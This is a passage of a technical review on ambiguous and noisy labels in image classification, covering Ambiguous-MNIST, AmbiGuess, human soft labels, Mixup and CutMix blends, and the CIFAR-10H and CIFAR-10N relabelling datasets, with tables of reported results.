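Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on Dirty-MNIST and then ran them on clear digits, ambiguous digits and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, which the networks had never seen. The entropy of the softmax output was low for clear digits, high for ambiguous ones, and anywhere from low to high for clothing. They also measured feature density, which is high when a network's internal representation of an input is close to those of its training images. In a network designed to preserve differences between inputs, density separated clothing from digits,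 but not clear digits from ambiguous ones. Their method uses density to reject unfamiliar inputs, then entropy to find ambiguity among the rest. It depends on the network's design, because the densities of clothing and digits overlapped in two older types, LeNet and VGG-16.

Mukhoti and colleagues also tried active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people label next. Each run began with 20 labelled MNIST digits and added five at a time. When the pool contained only ordinary MNIST, the classifier needed 245 training digits to reach 90% accuracy if the program chose by softmax entropy, and 160 if it chose by density. They then used a pool of 1,000 MNIST digits and 60,000 entries from Ambiguous-MNIST. With density, the classifier reached 70% accuracy after 240 digits. With softmax entropy, it never got beyond about 50%, because that method favours ambiguous digits, where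 extra labels help little.

### Conflicting labels without mistakes

Ambiguous-MNIST uses only the first step of the two-step model of labelling, so each label is drawn from a soft label and not flipped afterwards. Unlike random flipping, which changes only the recorded class, Ambiguous-MNIST changes the image itself, and the alternatives are mostly digits that look alike. For the most ambiguous examples in the notebook, the pairs of digits the ensemble ranks highest include 4 and 9, 3 and 8, and 1 and 7.

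If an image is split 70/30 between 4 and 9, two labels drawn for it will differ 42% of the time, though both are defensible. Such conflicts make the dataset useful for testing both noisy-label methods and uncertainty estimates. Researchers have used it in training experiments with methods such as RHO-LOSS, which selects the examples a model learns from.

The labels are defensible only if the ensemble's probabilities reflect what a person could see in the image. A digit with a 1% probability is still drawn as the label about once in a hundred times, even if nobody would read the image that way. If such digits had a total probability of 1% in every image, about 600 of the 60,000 training labels would be wrong. The construction has no step where people read the digits and could catch these errors.

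### AmbiGuess and the charge of circularity

Weiss and colleagues object to using classifiers to choose the images. They study supervisors, which are programs that flag inputs a classifier is likely to get wrong. Many supervisors rely on softmax entropy or a similar score. Ambiguous-MNIST consists of images selected using such scores, so comparing supervisors on it is circular and may favour those that resemble the selection method over those that work differently.

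As a precaution, Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the original classifiers, trained new ones, and found that the ambiguous digits had high entropy whatever the network's design. The result therefore doesn't depend on the five original LeNets, but classifiers trained on MNIST could still share tendencies that people don't have.

Weiss and colleagues' alternative, AmbiGuess, builds the ambiguity into the latent codes. They define an image as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero, whatever any particular model predicts. The method then works as follows:

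1. It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, so that a path from 0 to 7 can't pass through a region of 4s.
2. During training, a third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the codes of real images from random points in two target clusters, one for each class. The encoder learns to fool it, which moves the codes into the two clusters and leaves a gap between them.
3. It divides the gap into a grid and samples more often from cells where a small step changes the picture a lot, because this gives more varied images.
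4. The discriminator estimates how well each sampled point fits each class, and the two scores, rescaled to add up to one, become the soft label.

Weiss, Gómez and Tonella released a set of ambiguous digits whose dataset page, *Mnist-Ambiguous*, gives a typical label as 0.54 for 0 and 0.46 for 5. They trained 20 autoencoders for each of the 45 pairs of digits and kept only those whose discriminator sorted at least 90% of clear digits correctly. The two probabilities in a label differ by at most 0.25 in the test set (62.5/37.5) and 0.4 in the training set (70/30). The test set has 10,000 images. The paper reports 20,000 training images, but the dataset page lists 10,000. There is also a Fashion-MNIST version.

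To compare the two sets of digits, Weiss and colleagues trained four types of classifier on MNIST plus each dataset's own ambiguous training images.

| Average result on ambiguous test images | Ambiguous-MNIST | AmbiGuess |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded label is the classifier's first choice | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| Recorded label is among its first two choices | 90.9% | 98.0% |
| Its first two choices are the two intended digits | not calculable | 95.4% |
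| Entropy of its predictions | 0.88 | 1.22 |

They conclude that AmbiGuess is better at producing true ambiguity. Classifiers do split almost evenly between the two intended digits on its images. But part of the gap comes from the datasets' different purposes, since AmbiGuess test images are all close to an even split, while Ambiguous-MNIST deliberately covers a wide range. The higher entropy is also a mixed result. A soft label with two classes can't have an entropy above 1 bit (0.69 nats), so an average of 1.22 in either unit means that the classifiers also gave probability to other digits.

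Their more damaging finding is that 37% of the Ambiguous-MNIST inputs have unambiguous labels. Random drawing could explain most of this, because ten draws from a 95/5 soft label all give the same digit 60% of the time. If every test image were a choice between two digits, about 31% would have ten identical labels, given the entropies in the notebook.

Classifiers trained only on ordinary MNIST picked the two intended digits as their top two choices for only 32% of AmbiGuess images. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the images differ from such classifiers' training data as well as being ambiguous, and they recommend including ambiguous images in training. Pavlovic and colleagues inspected the digits and found that most looked like the combined pixels of two digits, unlike anything a person would write by hand. They also found overlap in the test set. AmbiGuess's soft labels come from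 a discriminator, so they too are a neural network's estimate of how people would read the image.

Weiss and colleagues used the ambiguous images to compare 16 supervisors and found that those best at spotting ambiguity were worse at spotting corrupted or invalid inputs, and vice versa.

### Six readers for each digit

Pavlovic and colleagues recruited 480 annotators in the US, France and Germany to read 2,484 digits from Ambiguous-MNIST and 3,045 from MNIST. (An appendix gives the number of annotators as 160, but 480 people with about 70 images each fits the roughly 33,600 responses.) Each image had about six annotators (range three to ten), who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Each person also saw three unmistakable digits, and the researchers excluded anyone who misread one.

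They turned each person's answers into probabilities and averaged them over the people who saw the image. In their main version, "unsure" counts half as much as "yes". Someone who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 therefore contributes 0.67 for 4 and 0.33 for 9. A second version gives both answers full weight. If someone rejects all ten digits, their vote goes to an extra class for images that aren't digits.

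| | MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Images with any disagreement | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| Images whose majority label differs from the original label | about 3% | about 33% |
| Average share of annotators unsure about at least one digit | 14% | 42% |
| Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.973 | 0.835 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The calculation leaves out people who chose more than one digit, so it understates the disagreement.

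These percentages apply only to the selected images and can't be used as estimates for the full datasets. Pavlovic and colleagues used dataset cartography, which sorts examples by how a model learns them, to include easy, ambiguous and hard digits. The hard digits are those to which a classifier kept giving a label other than the recorded one, so the selection probably contains more questionable labels than a random sample would. The disagreement figures also include slips, such as misreadings and misclicks. If each of six people had a 2% chance of a slip on a clear digit, 11% of clear digits would show some disagreement.

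For Ambiguous-MNIST, the original label in the 33% figure is the digit with the highest probability in the ensemble's soft label. Some of these labels would change even if the ensemble's probabilities were exactly right. If an image is split 55/45 between two digits and six people each choose one independently, the more probable digit loses the vote 26% of the time and ties 30% of the time.

Some of the original labels differ from the annotators' answer even where the vote was unanimous. A LeNet trained on human soft labels agreed with the annotators on 96.5% of the test images they had read unanimously, but with the original labels on only 80.2%. The two sets of labels must therefore differ on at least 16% of these images. The test set has only about 80 unanimous images, so the exact figure is uncertain. On the unanimous MNIST images, by contrast, switching from the original labels to the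 new ones changed no model's score.

The 3% for MNIST should be interpreted differently, because the original labels may record what the writer meant. Pavlovic and colleagues give the example of a digit that someone wrote as a 7 but most other people see as a 1. On the MNIST images with disagreement, models scored 1.4 to 4.7 points higher against the new majority labels than against the original ones, which Pavlovic and colleagues attribute to noise in the test labels. But for digits like that 7, the original label could be correct, and the higher score would mean only that the models' predictions match other readers' judgments more often than the writer's intent.

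### A ranking that depends on the labels

Pavlovic and colleagues trained each of three small networks six times on each kind of label. LeNet's results on the 373 Ambiguous-MNIST test images varied considerably with the choice of test labels.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy against the original synthetic labels | Accuracy against human majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original synthetic soft labels | 87.7% | 60.5% |
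| Human majority labels | 61.4% | 65.3% |
| Human soft labels, "unsure" at half weight | 63.7% | 71.6% |
| Human soft labels, "unsure" at full weight | 63.6% | 72.1% |

The model trained on synthetic labels leads by 24 points when the test labels are also synthetic, but comes last against human labels. The other two networks show the same reversal. The model has learned to predict the ensemble's output, and testing it on the same kind of output can't show whether people would agree. This supports Weiss and colleagues' suspicion of classifier-made ambiguity, although their concern was with comparing supervisors, while this experiment compares training labels.

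The models trained on synthetic labels were also not unsure about the same digits as people. For the network with two hidden layers, the correlation between the model's confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.10 with synthetic labels, −0.38 with human majority labels and −0.72 with human soft labels. A strongly negative value means the model tends to be less confident about digits that more annotators were unsure about.

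### Better labels or softer ones

Human soft labels could help a model by changing which digit has the highest probability and by showing how much support the other digits have. Earlier work had reported more accurate models without separating these two effects. Pavlovic and colleagues separated them by also training on the new majority labels, which have the same top digit as the soft labels but none of the other information. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the three networks, always against the human majority labels.

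| Test images | From original labels to new majority labels | From new majority labels to soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, with disagreement | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, with disagreement | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

On MNIST, relabelling has almost no effect, as expected when only 3% of the labels change. Soft labels also bring only small gains, most of them modest compared with the variation between training runs. On Ambiguous-MNIST, relabelling accounts for most of the improvement on images where people agree unanimously. On images where people disagree, soft labels contribute at least as much as relabelling, because there is often no clear majority label to use as the correction.

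The separation is less clean for Ambiguous-MNIST than for MNIST. Its original labels were already soft, so the first step both changes the top digit and discards the other probabilities. If discarding them hurts accuracy, as the second step suggests, having people relabel the digits helps more than the first column shows.

Soft labels affected the models' probabilities more than their accuracy. Pavlovic and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, to measure how far a model's predictions were from the human soft labels. For LeNet on Ambiguous-MNIST images with disagreement, the divergence was 1.61 after training on synthetic labels, 0.91 with human majority labels and 0.48 with human soft labels. On MNIST images with disagreement, it was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. On unanimous images, LeNet did about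 equally well with majority and soft labels. Six annotators per image were enough for these gains, compared with about 50 in CIFAR-10H, a set of human soft labels for small photographs.

The networks in these experiments were deliberately simple, with at most a few layers, and each was trained on about 2,000 digits. A digit image also contains only one small object and no background. Pavlovic and colleagues caution against expecting the same results from natural photographs, medical images or text, and they leave open whether newer generators could produce soft labels closer to human judgment. They also ran a preliminary check on CIFAR-S, another set of small photographs with human soft labels, using four kinds of network, including a vision transformer. Soft labels again made the models' confidence more consistent across training runs.

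## Images blended from several sources: Mixup, CutMix and PatchMix

Researchers can control how ambiguous generated digits are, but the digits are small shapes on an empty background. Researchers can control ambiguity in photographs in a similar way, by combining several into one picture. They know which photographs went into each blend and in what proportions, so they can give the blend a soft label without asking anyone to look at it.

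Most blending methods began as training aids, not as tests of ambiguity. They give a classifier new images at every step, which makes the original images harder to memorise.

### Averaging pixels and pasting patches

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced the simplest method, which averages two images pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λx_A + (1 − λ)x_B

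ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B

Here x_A and x_B are the pixel values of the two images, and y_A and y_B are their hard labels, with 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other class. The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, blending a dog photograph (A) with a cat photograph (B) gives a dog with a fainter cat showing through, and the soft label is 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat. For each blend, the program draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Setting α to 1 makes all values equally likely, while a small α mostly gives values near 0 or 1, so that one image dominates.

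With ten equally common classes and α = 1, the soft labels have an average entropy of 0.45 nats, or 0.65 bits. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the training loss can't fall below this figure, even for a model that predicts every soft label exactly.

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, cut a rectangle out of one image and paste it into another:

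x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B

M is a mask with a 1 for each pixel from image A and a 0 for each pixel from image B, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The label formula is the same as Mixup's, but λ is now the share of the area that comes from image A. For images W pixels wide and H pixels high, the rectangle is W√(1 − λ) wide and H√(1 − λ) high.

CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so a 16-by-16 patch covers a quarter of the image. If the patch comes from a cat photograph and the rest from a dog photograph, CutMix labels the result 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat.

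*Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) extends CutMix to more than two images with a method called PatchMix. Each pixel still comes from exactly one source. If four sources have different classes and equal shares of the image, the soft label gives 0.25 to each of the four classes and has an entropy of 2 bits.

Training on blended images improves accuracy on ordinary test images. Yun and colleagues report that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had an error rate of 23.7% on ImageNet without blending, 22.6% with Mixup and 21.4% with CutMix. But the labels given to blended images can be useful in training without describing those images correctly.

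### Labels for objects that aren't there

The area of a patch can be a poor guide to what it shows. Suppose the dog in the example occupies 300 pixels of its photograph and the patch covers 240 of them. Only 60 dog pixels remain, perhaps a tail, but the label is still 0.75 for dog. If the patch comes from a corner of the cat photograph that contains only carpet, the label gives 0.25 to a cat that isn't in the blended image. *SUMix* (Qin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "Label MisMatch" and shows a CutMix example in which the patch hides most of a shark.

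In *OA-CutMix*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) used SAM3, a program that outlines objects, to find the labelled object in ImageNet training images. They then compared CutMix's area-based weight for the main image with that image's share of the visible object pixels. The two differed by 21.5 percentage points on average, and their correlation was only 0.59. In 13.3% of blends, the pasted patch contained no part of its object, yet that object's class still received an average weight of 15.3%. In another 3.7%, the patch completely hid the main image's object, whose class kept an average weight of 45.4%. These "ghost labels", as the paper calls them, occurred in 33% of blends for the smallest fifth of objects.

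Their remedy, OA-CutMix, leaves the picture alone and changes the weights. If f_A and f_B are the numbers of visible object pixels from the two images, the weight for image A becomes

λ_oa = f_A / (f_A + f_B).

If 60 dog pixels remain and the patch adds 180 cat pixels, dog gets 60/240 = 0.25 and cat gets 0.75, the reverse of CutMix's weights. In a second version, f_A and f_B are the fractions of each object that are visible, so that small objects aren't at a disadvantage. If the whole cat covered 360 pixels, the fractions are 0.2 for the dog and 0.5 for the cat, and dog's weight is 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29.

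Nauen and colleagues used three datasets to train two sizes of ResNet and two of DeiT, a newer type of network called a vision transformer. The table gives averages for the version that uses visible fractions. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| | No blending | CutMix | OA-CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, DeiT | 61.7% | 74.0% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy, ResNet | 72.1% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
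| Calibration error, DeiT | 14.8% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Calibration error, ResNet | 9.3% | 9.1% | 4.8% |

The accuracy gains over CutMix were largest for small objects, where area-based labels are least accurate. But more accurate labels may not explain all of the improvement. Nauen and colleagues shuffled the object outlines between images of different classes, so that the weights no longer matched the picture. On TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, the shuffled outlines still produced between 19% and 60% of the gain over CutMix, depending on the network and the version of the formula.

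Visible area is also only a rough measure of evidence for a label, since a dog's face takes up fewer pixels than its flank but makes the dog much easier to identify. Qin and colleagues instead weight each source's label during training according to how closely the classifier's output for the blend resembles its output for that source. The labels then depend on a network's output, as they do in Ambiguous-MNIST.

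### Two visible parts or one uncertain whole

When a CutMix patch includes the object from its source image, the picture resembles the photograph of a dog and a cat on the same sofa, with each animal recognisable in its own region. An even Mixup blend has no region that belongs to one animal alone, and a viewer may see one animal, both or neither. Yun and colleagues describe such images as "locally ambiguous and unnatural". Ambiguous-MNIST images, which are made from blended latent codes, are also ambiguous as a whole, but each shows a single shape.

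A blend can even look like something in neither source. For example, a 3 laid over a 6 might pass for an 8. Liu, Wang and colleagues call a Mixup label noisy if its highest-weighted class differs from the class the blended image most strongly supports. If the blend looks most like a class from neither source, the label is wrong whatever the value of λ. They show that Mixup must produce some noisy labels unless the true class probabilities change linearly from one image to another, which seems unlikely for real categories.

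They link these labels to a problem with long training. On CIFAR-10, the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with Mixup began to fall after about 200 passes through the data, whereas without Mixup it did not. They attribute this to the model first learning the correct pattern and later fitting the wrong labels, although they derive this for a simplified regression problem, not for classification.

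### How people label blends

People rarely recognise both images in an even blend. *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images* (Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 600 people, half of whom saw 50/50 blends of ImageNet photographs for a tenth of a second each and typed what they saw. They recognised only one of the two images in 70.5% of trials, both in 6.0% and neither in 23.2%. The strength of the edges in the two images was enough to predict 74% of people's choices, so the choice wasn't random. Annotators, however, can usually look at an image for much longer than these viewers did.

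In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) asked 159 people to judge Mixup images made from CIFAR-10 photographs. In one experiment, 70 people looked at 11 blends of a pair of photographs, with λ from 0 to 1, and chose the one they thought others would see as an even mixture. On average they chose λ close to 0.5, but for 101 of the 249 pairs, the average choice was at least 0.15 away from 0.5 in at least one version of the task.

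Another 81 people saw a single blend, were told which two classes it combined, and estimated the proportions. Their median estimates followed an S-shaped curve, steepest near the even blend, instead of Mixup's straight line. Estimates for some individual pictures were much further from that line. The average estimate for one even blend of a bird and a cat was 99% bird. People were less confident about even blends (0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1) than about blends with 90% of one image (0.79).

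Both groups knew the two classes in advance. When Collins and colleagues asked eight people what others would see in 100 blends, without naming the classes, 38.3% of the probability in the resulting soft labels went to classes that neither source image belonged to. That figure is uncertain because only two people judged each image, and the method of building the soft labels spread some probability over every class that a person hadn't ruled out. CIFAR-10 photographs are also so small that some are hard to recognise even before blending.

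In an experiment by Collins and colleagues, people's estimates of a blend's proportions made better training labels than Mixup's only when the labels also reflected how unsure people were. They trained networks on 7,000 ordinary images, with and without 2,070 blends, and compared the networks' predictions with human soft labels for ordinary photographs. The cross-entropy, for which lower is better, was 2.02 without the blends, 1.65 with Mixup's labels and 1.78 with people's estimated proportions. It fell to 1.48 when the labels based on people's estimates also spread more probability over all ten classes for blends that people were less sure about.

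### What counts as the correct answer

Researchers know exactly which images went into a blend, just as the makers of SQUID-E know which event a video frame came from, but this doesn't settle which label is correct. In their tests on blends, Zhang and colleagues count a prediction as a miss only if it names neither source class, in effect treating both classes as correct. This suits a CutMix image with two recognisable animals, but it would also accept "cat" when the patch taken from a cat photo shows only carpet.

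Using the class of the larger source as the reference label gives each image one label, except for an even blend, which gets none. If the cat is the smaller source, the label "cat" counts as an error even when the cat is plainly visible. Using the mixing weights instead avoids both problems, but they describe how the program made the image, which may differ from what people see.

Yun and colleagues compared these options as training labels for CutMix images on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The error rate on ordinary test images was 14.47% with area-based weights, 15.17% with an even split, and 15.89% with the larger source's class alone, compared with 16.45% without blending. Area-based weights therefore worked best for training, but the test images weren't blended, so the results don't show which label best describes a blend.

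### From a soft label to one recorded class

An ordinary dataset would record only one class for each blend. Xie and colleagues imitate this by drawing one class at random from the soft label, as in the first step of the two-step model of labelling, and call the result a quantized label.

For the blend with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, one draw in four gives "cat", so a benchmark that used the larger source as the reference would report 25% noise for such images. Those "cat" labels are defensible if the cat is visible, but corrupted if the patch shows only carpet. Given the ghost-label rates for ImageNet, drawing one class from each CutMix soft label would give the class of an object with no visible pixels about 3.7% of the time (0.133 × 0.153 + 0.037 × 0.454), so a dataset built this way can contain real errors that nobody added on purpose.

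Xie and colleagues made CIFAR-10Q and CIFAR-100Q from the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each has one version that averages two images with Mixup and another that combines four with PatchMix. To set the weights, the program picks among the source images at random a fixed number of times and weights each by its share of the picks. If it picks four times between a dog and a cat and gets the dog three times, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. These weights form the soft label, from which the program draws one class. The classifier receives the blended image and that class, but not the weights.

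### Treating the other classes as unlabelled

If a blended image is half cat but recorded as "dog", the usual training loss treats it as an example of something that isn't a cat. Xie and colleagues propose an alternative based on positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a yes-or-no classifier from known positive examples and a pool of examples that could be positive or negative. They ask a separate yes-or-no question for each class. For "dog", the images recorded as dogs are positive and all the others are unlabelled, because they may contain a dog too.

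The loss for each class is

π₁R_p⁺ + max(R_u⁻ − π₂R_p⁻, 0).

R_p⁺ is the average penalty on the positive images when the right answer is "yes". R_u⁻ is the average penalty on the unlabelled images when the right answer is "no". This second penalty is too high because some unlabelled images do contain a dog. The method therefore subtracts an estimate of the excess, π₂R_p⁻, where R_p⁻ is the penalty that known dog images would receive if the right answer were "no" and π₂ is the assumed share of images that contain a dog. A flexible model can make the difference negative by overfitting, so the formula replaces negative values with zero. The average over all classes is the class-wise positive-unlabelled (CPU) loss.

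Xie and colleagues set π₁ to 0.1 and π₂ to the number of photographs in each blend divided by the number of classes, which is 0.4 for four photographs and ten classes. Nobody would have an equivalent to the number of photographs for naturally ambiguous images, but a rough guess may be enough, since accuracy varied only from 72.7% to 71.6% as π₂ went from 0.35 to 0.45.

Positive-unlabelled learning also assumes that the positive examples are typical of all images that contain the class. Quantized labels don't quite meet this assumption, because a blend that is mostly dog is more likely to be labelled "dog" than one with a small dog patch.

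### Results on CIFAR-10Q and CIFAR-100Q

Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each method and tested it on unblended CIFAR test images. The table shows some of these methods. Generalized and symmetric cross-entropy are losses designed to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Co-Teaching, ELR and DivideMix are more elaborate training methods for noisy labels. The method in the last row combines the CPU loss with FixMatch, a method for learning from unlabelled images.

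| Method | CIFAR-10Q, two-source Mixup | CIFAR-10Q, four-source PatchMix | CIFAR-100Q, two-source Mixup | CIFAR-100Q, four-source PatchMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 73.8% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 22.9% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 78.0% | 62.4% | 42.0% | 23.6% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 77.2% | 59.9% | 42.5% | 26.7% |
| Co-Teaching | 80.7% | 67.6% | 46.7% | 29.5% |
| ELR | 82.8% | 71.2% | 49.7% | 31.3% |
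| DivideMix | 82.5% | 70.9% | 54.3% | 35.2% |
| CPU loss | 81.8% | 72.5% | 51.9% | 40.3% |
| CPU loss with FixMatch | 82.7% | 74.5% | 56.3% | 45.7% |

These are the best test accuracies reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic for every method.

On four-source CIFAR-10Q, the two robust losses scored lower than plain cross-entropy, although the gap for generalized cross-entropy was smaller than the variation between runs. The CPU loss scored highest, 1.6 points above DivideMix. Its largest advantage was on four-source CIFAR-100Q, where it beat the best existing method in the full comparison by 4.2 points. With two-source Mixup, DivideMix beat the plain CPU loss on both datasets.

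Xie and colleagues argue that quantized labels are a different problem from label noise, because noisy-label methods assume that each image has one correct label. Several of those methods still helped a great deal with quantized labels. DivideMix, for example, improved on plain cross-entropy by 7.6 points on four-source CIFAR-10Q and by 18.9 points on two-source CIFAR-100Q.

They also used a neural network to generate more realistic blends, with half of each face from one kind of animal and half from another. On ordinary test faces, the best accuracy was 94.3% with the CPU loss, 89.1% with Co-Teaching and 70.6% with a variant called Co-Teaching+. They concluded that noisy-label methods can't handle such images well. However, Co-Teaching came second of the six methods tested, which didn't include plain cross-entropy.

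### Conflicting labels or changed images

Ambiguity may not explain the 63.3% accuracy of plain cross-entropy, because CIFAR-10Q changes the images as well as the labels. The classifier trains on blends and is then tested on whole photographs. It may do badly because the labels conflict, because whole photographs differ from the blends it trained on, or because each blend shows less of each object.

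Experiments with randomly flipped labels give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost to wrong labels alone. The label drawn for a two-source blend matches the larger source at least half the time on average, so if the larger source counts as correct, at most about 50% of the labels are wrong. Random pairing spreads these errors over the other classes. *SelectMix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images reached 83.0% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped uniformly, and 74.9% with 60% flipped. Zhang and colleagues reached 81.2% with a similar network after replacing half of the labels at random. Plain cross-entropy reached only 73.8% on two-source CIFAR-10Q, even though fewer labels were wrong than in the 60% experiment. Differences in training set-up may affect these results, but the gap suggests that the changed images account for a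 substantial part of the lost accuracy.

Training on blended images can improve a classifier's accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Mixup with α = 1 raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 94.4% to 95.8%. However, their classifier was trained with the full soft labels and with new blends at every step, including many in which one photograph dominated.

Mixup can protect a classifier from corrupted labels. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, it raised accuracy at the end of training from 55.4% to 87.3% when half of the labels were replaced at random. Citing earlier work, Liu, Li and colleagues write that Mixup lowers accuracy by 12 points when 40% of labels are flipped, but in their own experiment it raised the best accuracy from 83.0% to 84.4%.

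A few more runs could separate the effects in CIFAR-10Q. Training on the same blends with their full soft labels would show how much recording only one class hurts performance. Training on the larger source photographs, unblended but with the same drawn labels, would show how much conflicting labels alone hurt it. Testing on new blends, with answer sets checked by people, would show whether the classifier had learned to recognise more than one object in a picture. Xie and colleagues include none of these comparisons in their results tables.

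## Repeated human labelling of the same images

Most photographs, unlike blended images, come with no record of what went into them. To find out whether a photograph is ambiguous, researchers therefore usually ask several people to label it and count the votes for each label.

Suppose 50 people label a small, blurry photograph of a deer. If 30 answer "deer" and 20 answer "horse", the image is probably ambiguous, because people who click the wrong button rarely all click the same one. If 47 answer "deer" and the other three answer "ship", "frog" and "truck", those three votes are probably slips. Both conclusions assume that mistakes are rare and don't favour any particular class, which the votes alone can't confirm.

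Repeated labelling can mislead when annotators share the same mistake. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid people to label CIFAR-100 and found that they often confused "aquatic mammals" with "fish". If votes on a photograph of a dolphin split between those two groups, the image looks ambiguous, even though a dolphin isn't a fish. If nearly everyone chooses "fish", the wrong label looks reliable. For images with the reference labels "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar", annotators most often chose another class, so more votes of the same kind would probably have made that class look more certain.

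### CIFAR-10H

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and released them as CIFAR-10H. They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person labelled 200 images, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten class names around the picture. The researchers asked them to be fast and accurate but set no time limit. They showed an obvious image every 20 trials as an attention check and excluded the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. Each image received 47 to 63 labels, with an average of 51.

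Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution, 32 by 32 pixels, makes people disagree more than they would about sharp photographs. They also shuffled the positions of the class names between participants, so that misclicks would land on different classes for different people. A large vote for one alternative label is therefore unlikely to come from misclicks.

*Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on average, 95.4% of an image's votes match its majority label. But *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that people agreed unanimously on only 35.7% of the images. Both figures can be true because, with 51 votes per image, even rare slips prevent unanimity on many images. If every image were perfectly clear and each vote had a 2% chance of being a slip, only about 36% of images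 would receive unanimous votes.

But slips at that rate would account for less than half of the dissenting votes, and the rest must be concentrated on fewer images. Peterson and colleagues found most of the disagreement in about 30% of the images. If those 30% never get a unanimous vote, a slip rate of 1.3% on the other 70% would produce the observed share of unanimous images. Just over half of the images with any disagreement would then be clear pictures with one or two stray votes.

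### CIFAR-10N and its "worst" labels

Wei and colleagues wanted to study realistic label noise, so they collected new labels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Three people labelled each image, and the researchers used their answers to build the five sets of labels that make up CIFAR-10N.

| Label set | How Wei and colleagues chose the label | Labels that differ from the reference |
|---|---|---|
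| Aggregate | Majority of the three, or one at random if all three differ | 9.03% |
| Random 1 | The first label submitted | 17.23% |
| Random 2 | The second label submitted | 18.12% |
| Random 3 | The third label submitted | 17.64% |
| Worst | A random non-reference label if there is one, otherwise the reference label | 40.21% |

The 40.21% is the share of images for which at least one of three people gave a label other than the reference, not the error rate of an unusually bad group of annotators. The clean part of the "worst" set contains only images on which all three people matched the reference. Every other image goes into the noisy part with a label that differs from the reference, and the benchmark treats all of those labels as errors.

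The table below shows the effect on three kinds of image, if people label independently and the reference is the more probable class.

| Image | Chance that one person's label counts as noise | Chance that the "worst" label counts as noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, with a 5% slip rate | 5% | 14% |
| Split 70/30, no slips | 30% | 66% |
| Split 60/40, no slips | 40% | 78% |

An image with a 60/40 split therefore usually counts as noisy even if all three people labelled it carefully. The rule also picks up accidental mistakes, which nearly triples the chance that a clear image counts as noisy.

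The result also depends heavily on the number of annotators. The same rule would give CIFAR-10H a noise rate of at least 64%, because 64% of its images have at least one dissenting vote, even though only about 5% of individual votes differ from the reference label.

Some of the reference labels may also be wrong. All three annotators agreed on 60.27% of the images but matched the reference on only 59.79%, so they unanimously chose another class for about 240 images. CIFAR's creators had found the images by searching the web for class names and then asked students to reject the ones that didn't fit. A student checking whether a blurry picture could be a cat may accept it, even if an annotator choosing among ten classes might call it a dog. Schmarje and colleagues show images labelled "cat" in CIFAR-10 for which between 4% and 100% of the CIFAR-10H votes were for "cat". For some of these images,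 most votes were for dog, frog or deer instead.

### Which classes people confuse

Most of the disagreement in CIFAR-10N is between similar classes. Annotators most often confuse trucks with automobiles, and when they mislabel an animal, they tend to choose another animal. They also choose "automobile" more often than "truck" and "horse" more often than "deer", although the reference labels contain equal numbers of each.

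Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors depend on the image as well as its class. They used a neural network to sort the images of each class into five groups of similar pictures, then compared the human labels with artificial noise that had the same average transition matrix. The human labels varied between groups far more than the artificial ones (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶ overall), and "automobile" was the only class without a significant difference. This is good evidence of instance-dependent noise, but it doesn't show whether the images are ambiguous, since people may mislabel some clear images more often than others.

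CIFAR-100N, a companion set with one new label for each CIFAR-100 training image, contains clearer examples of defensible labels that count as noise. Several photographs of a man holding a flatfish have the reference label "flatfish", but annotators tend to answer "man". The reported noise rate of 40.20% includes such labels as well as real errors, such as calling a dolphin a fish. Wei and colleagues did not estimate how many of each there are.

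### Why the two error rates differ

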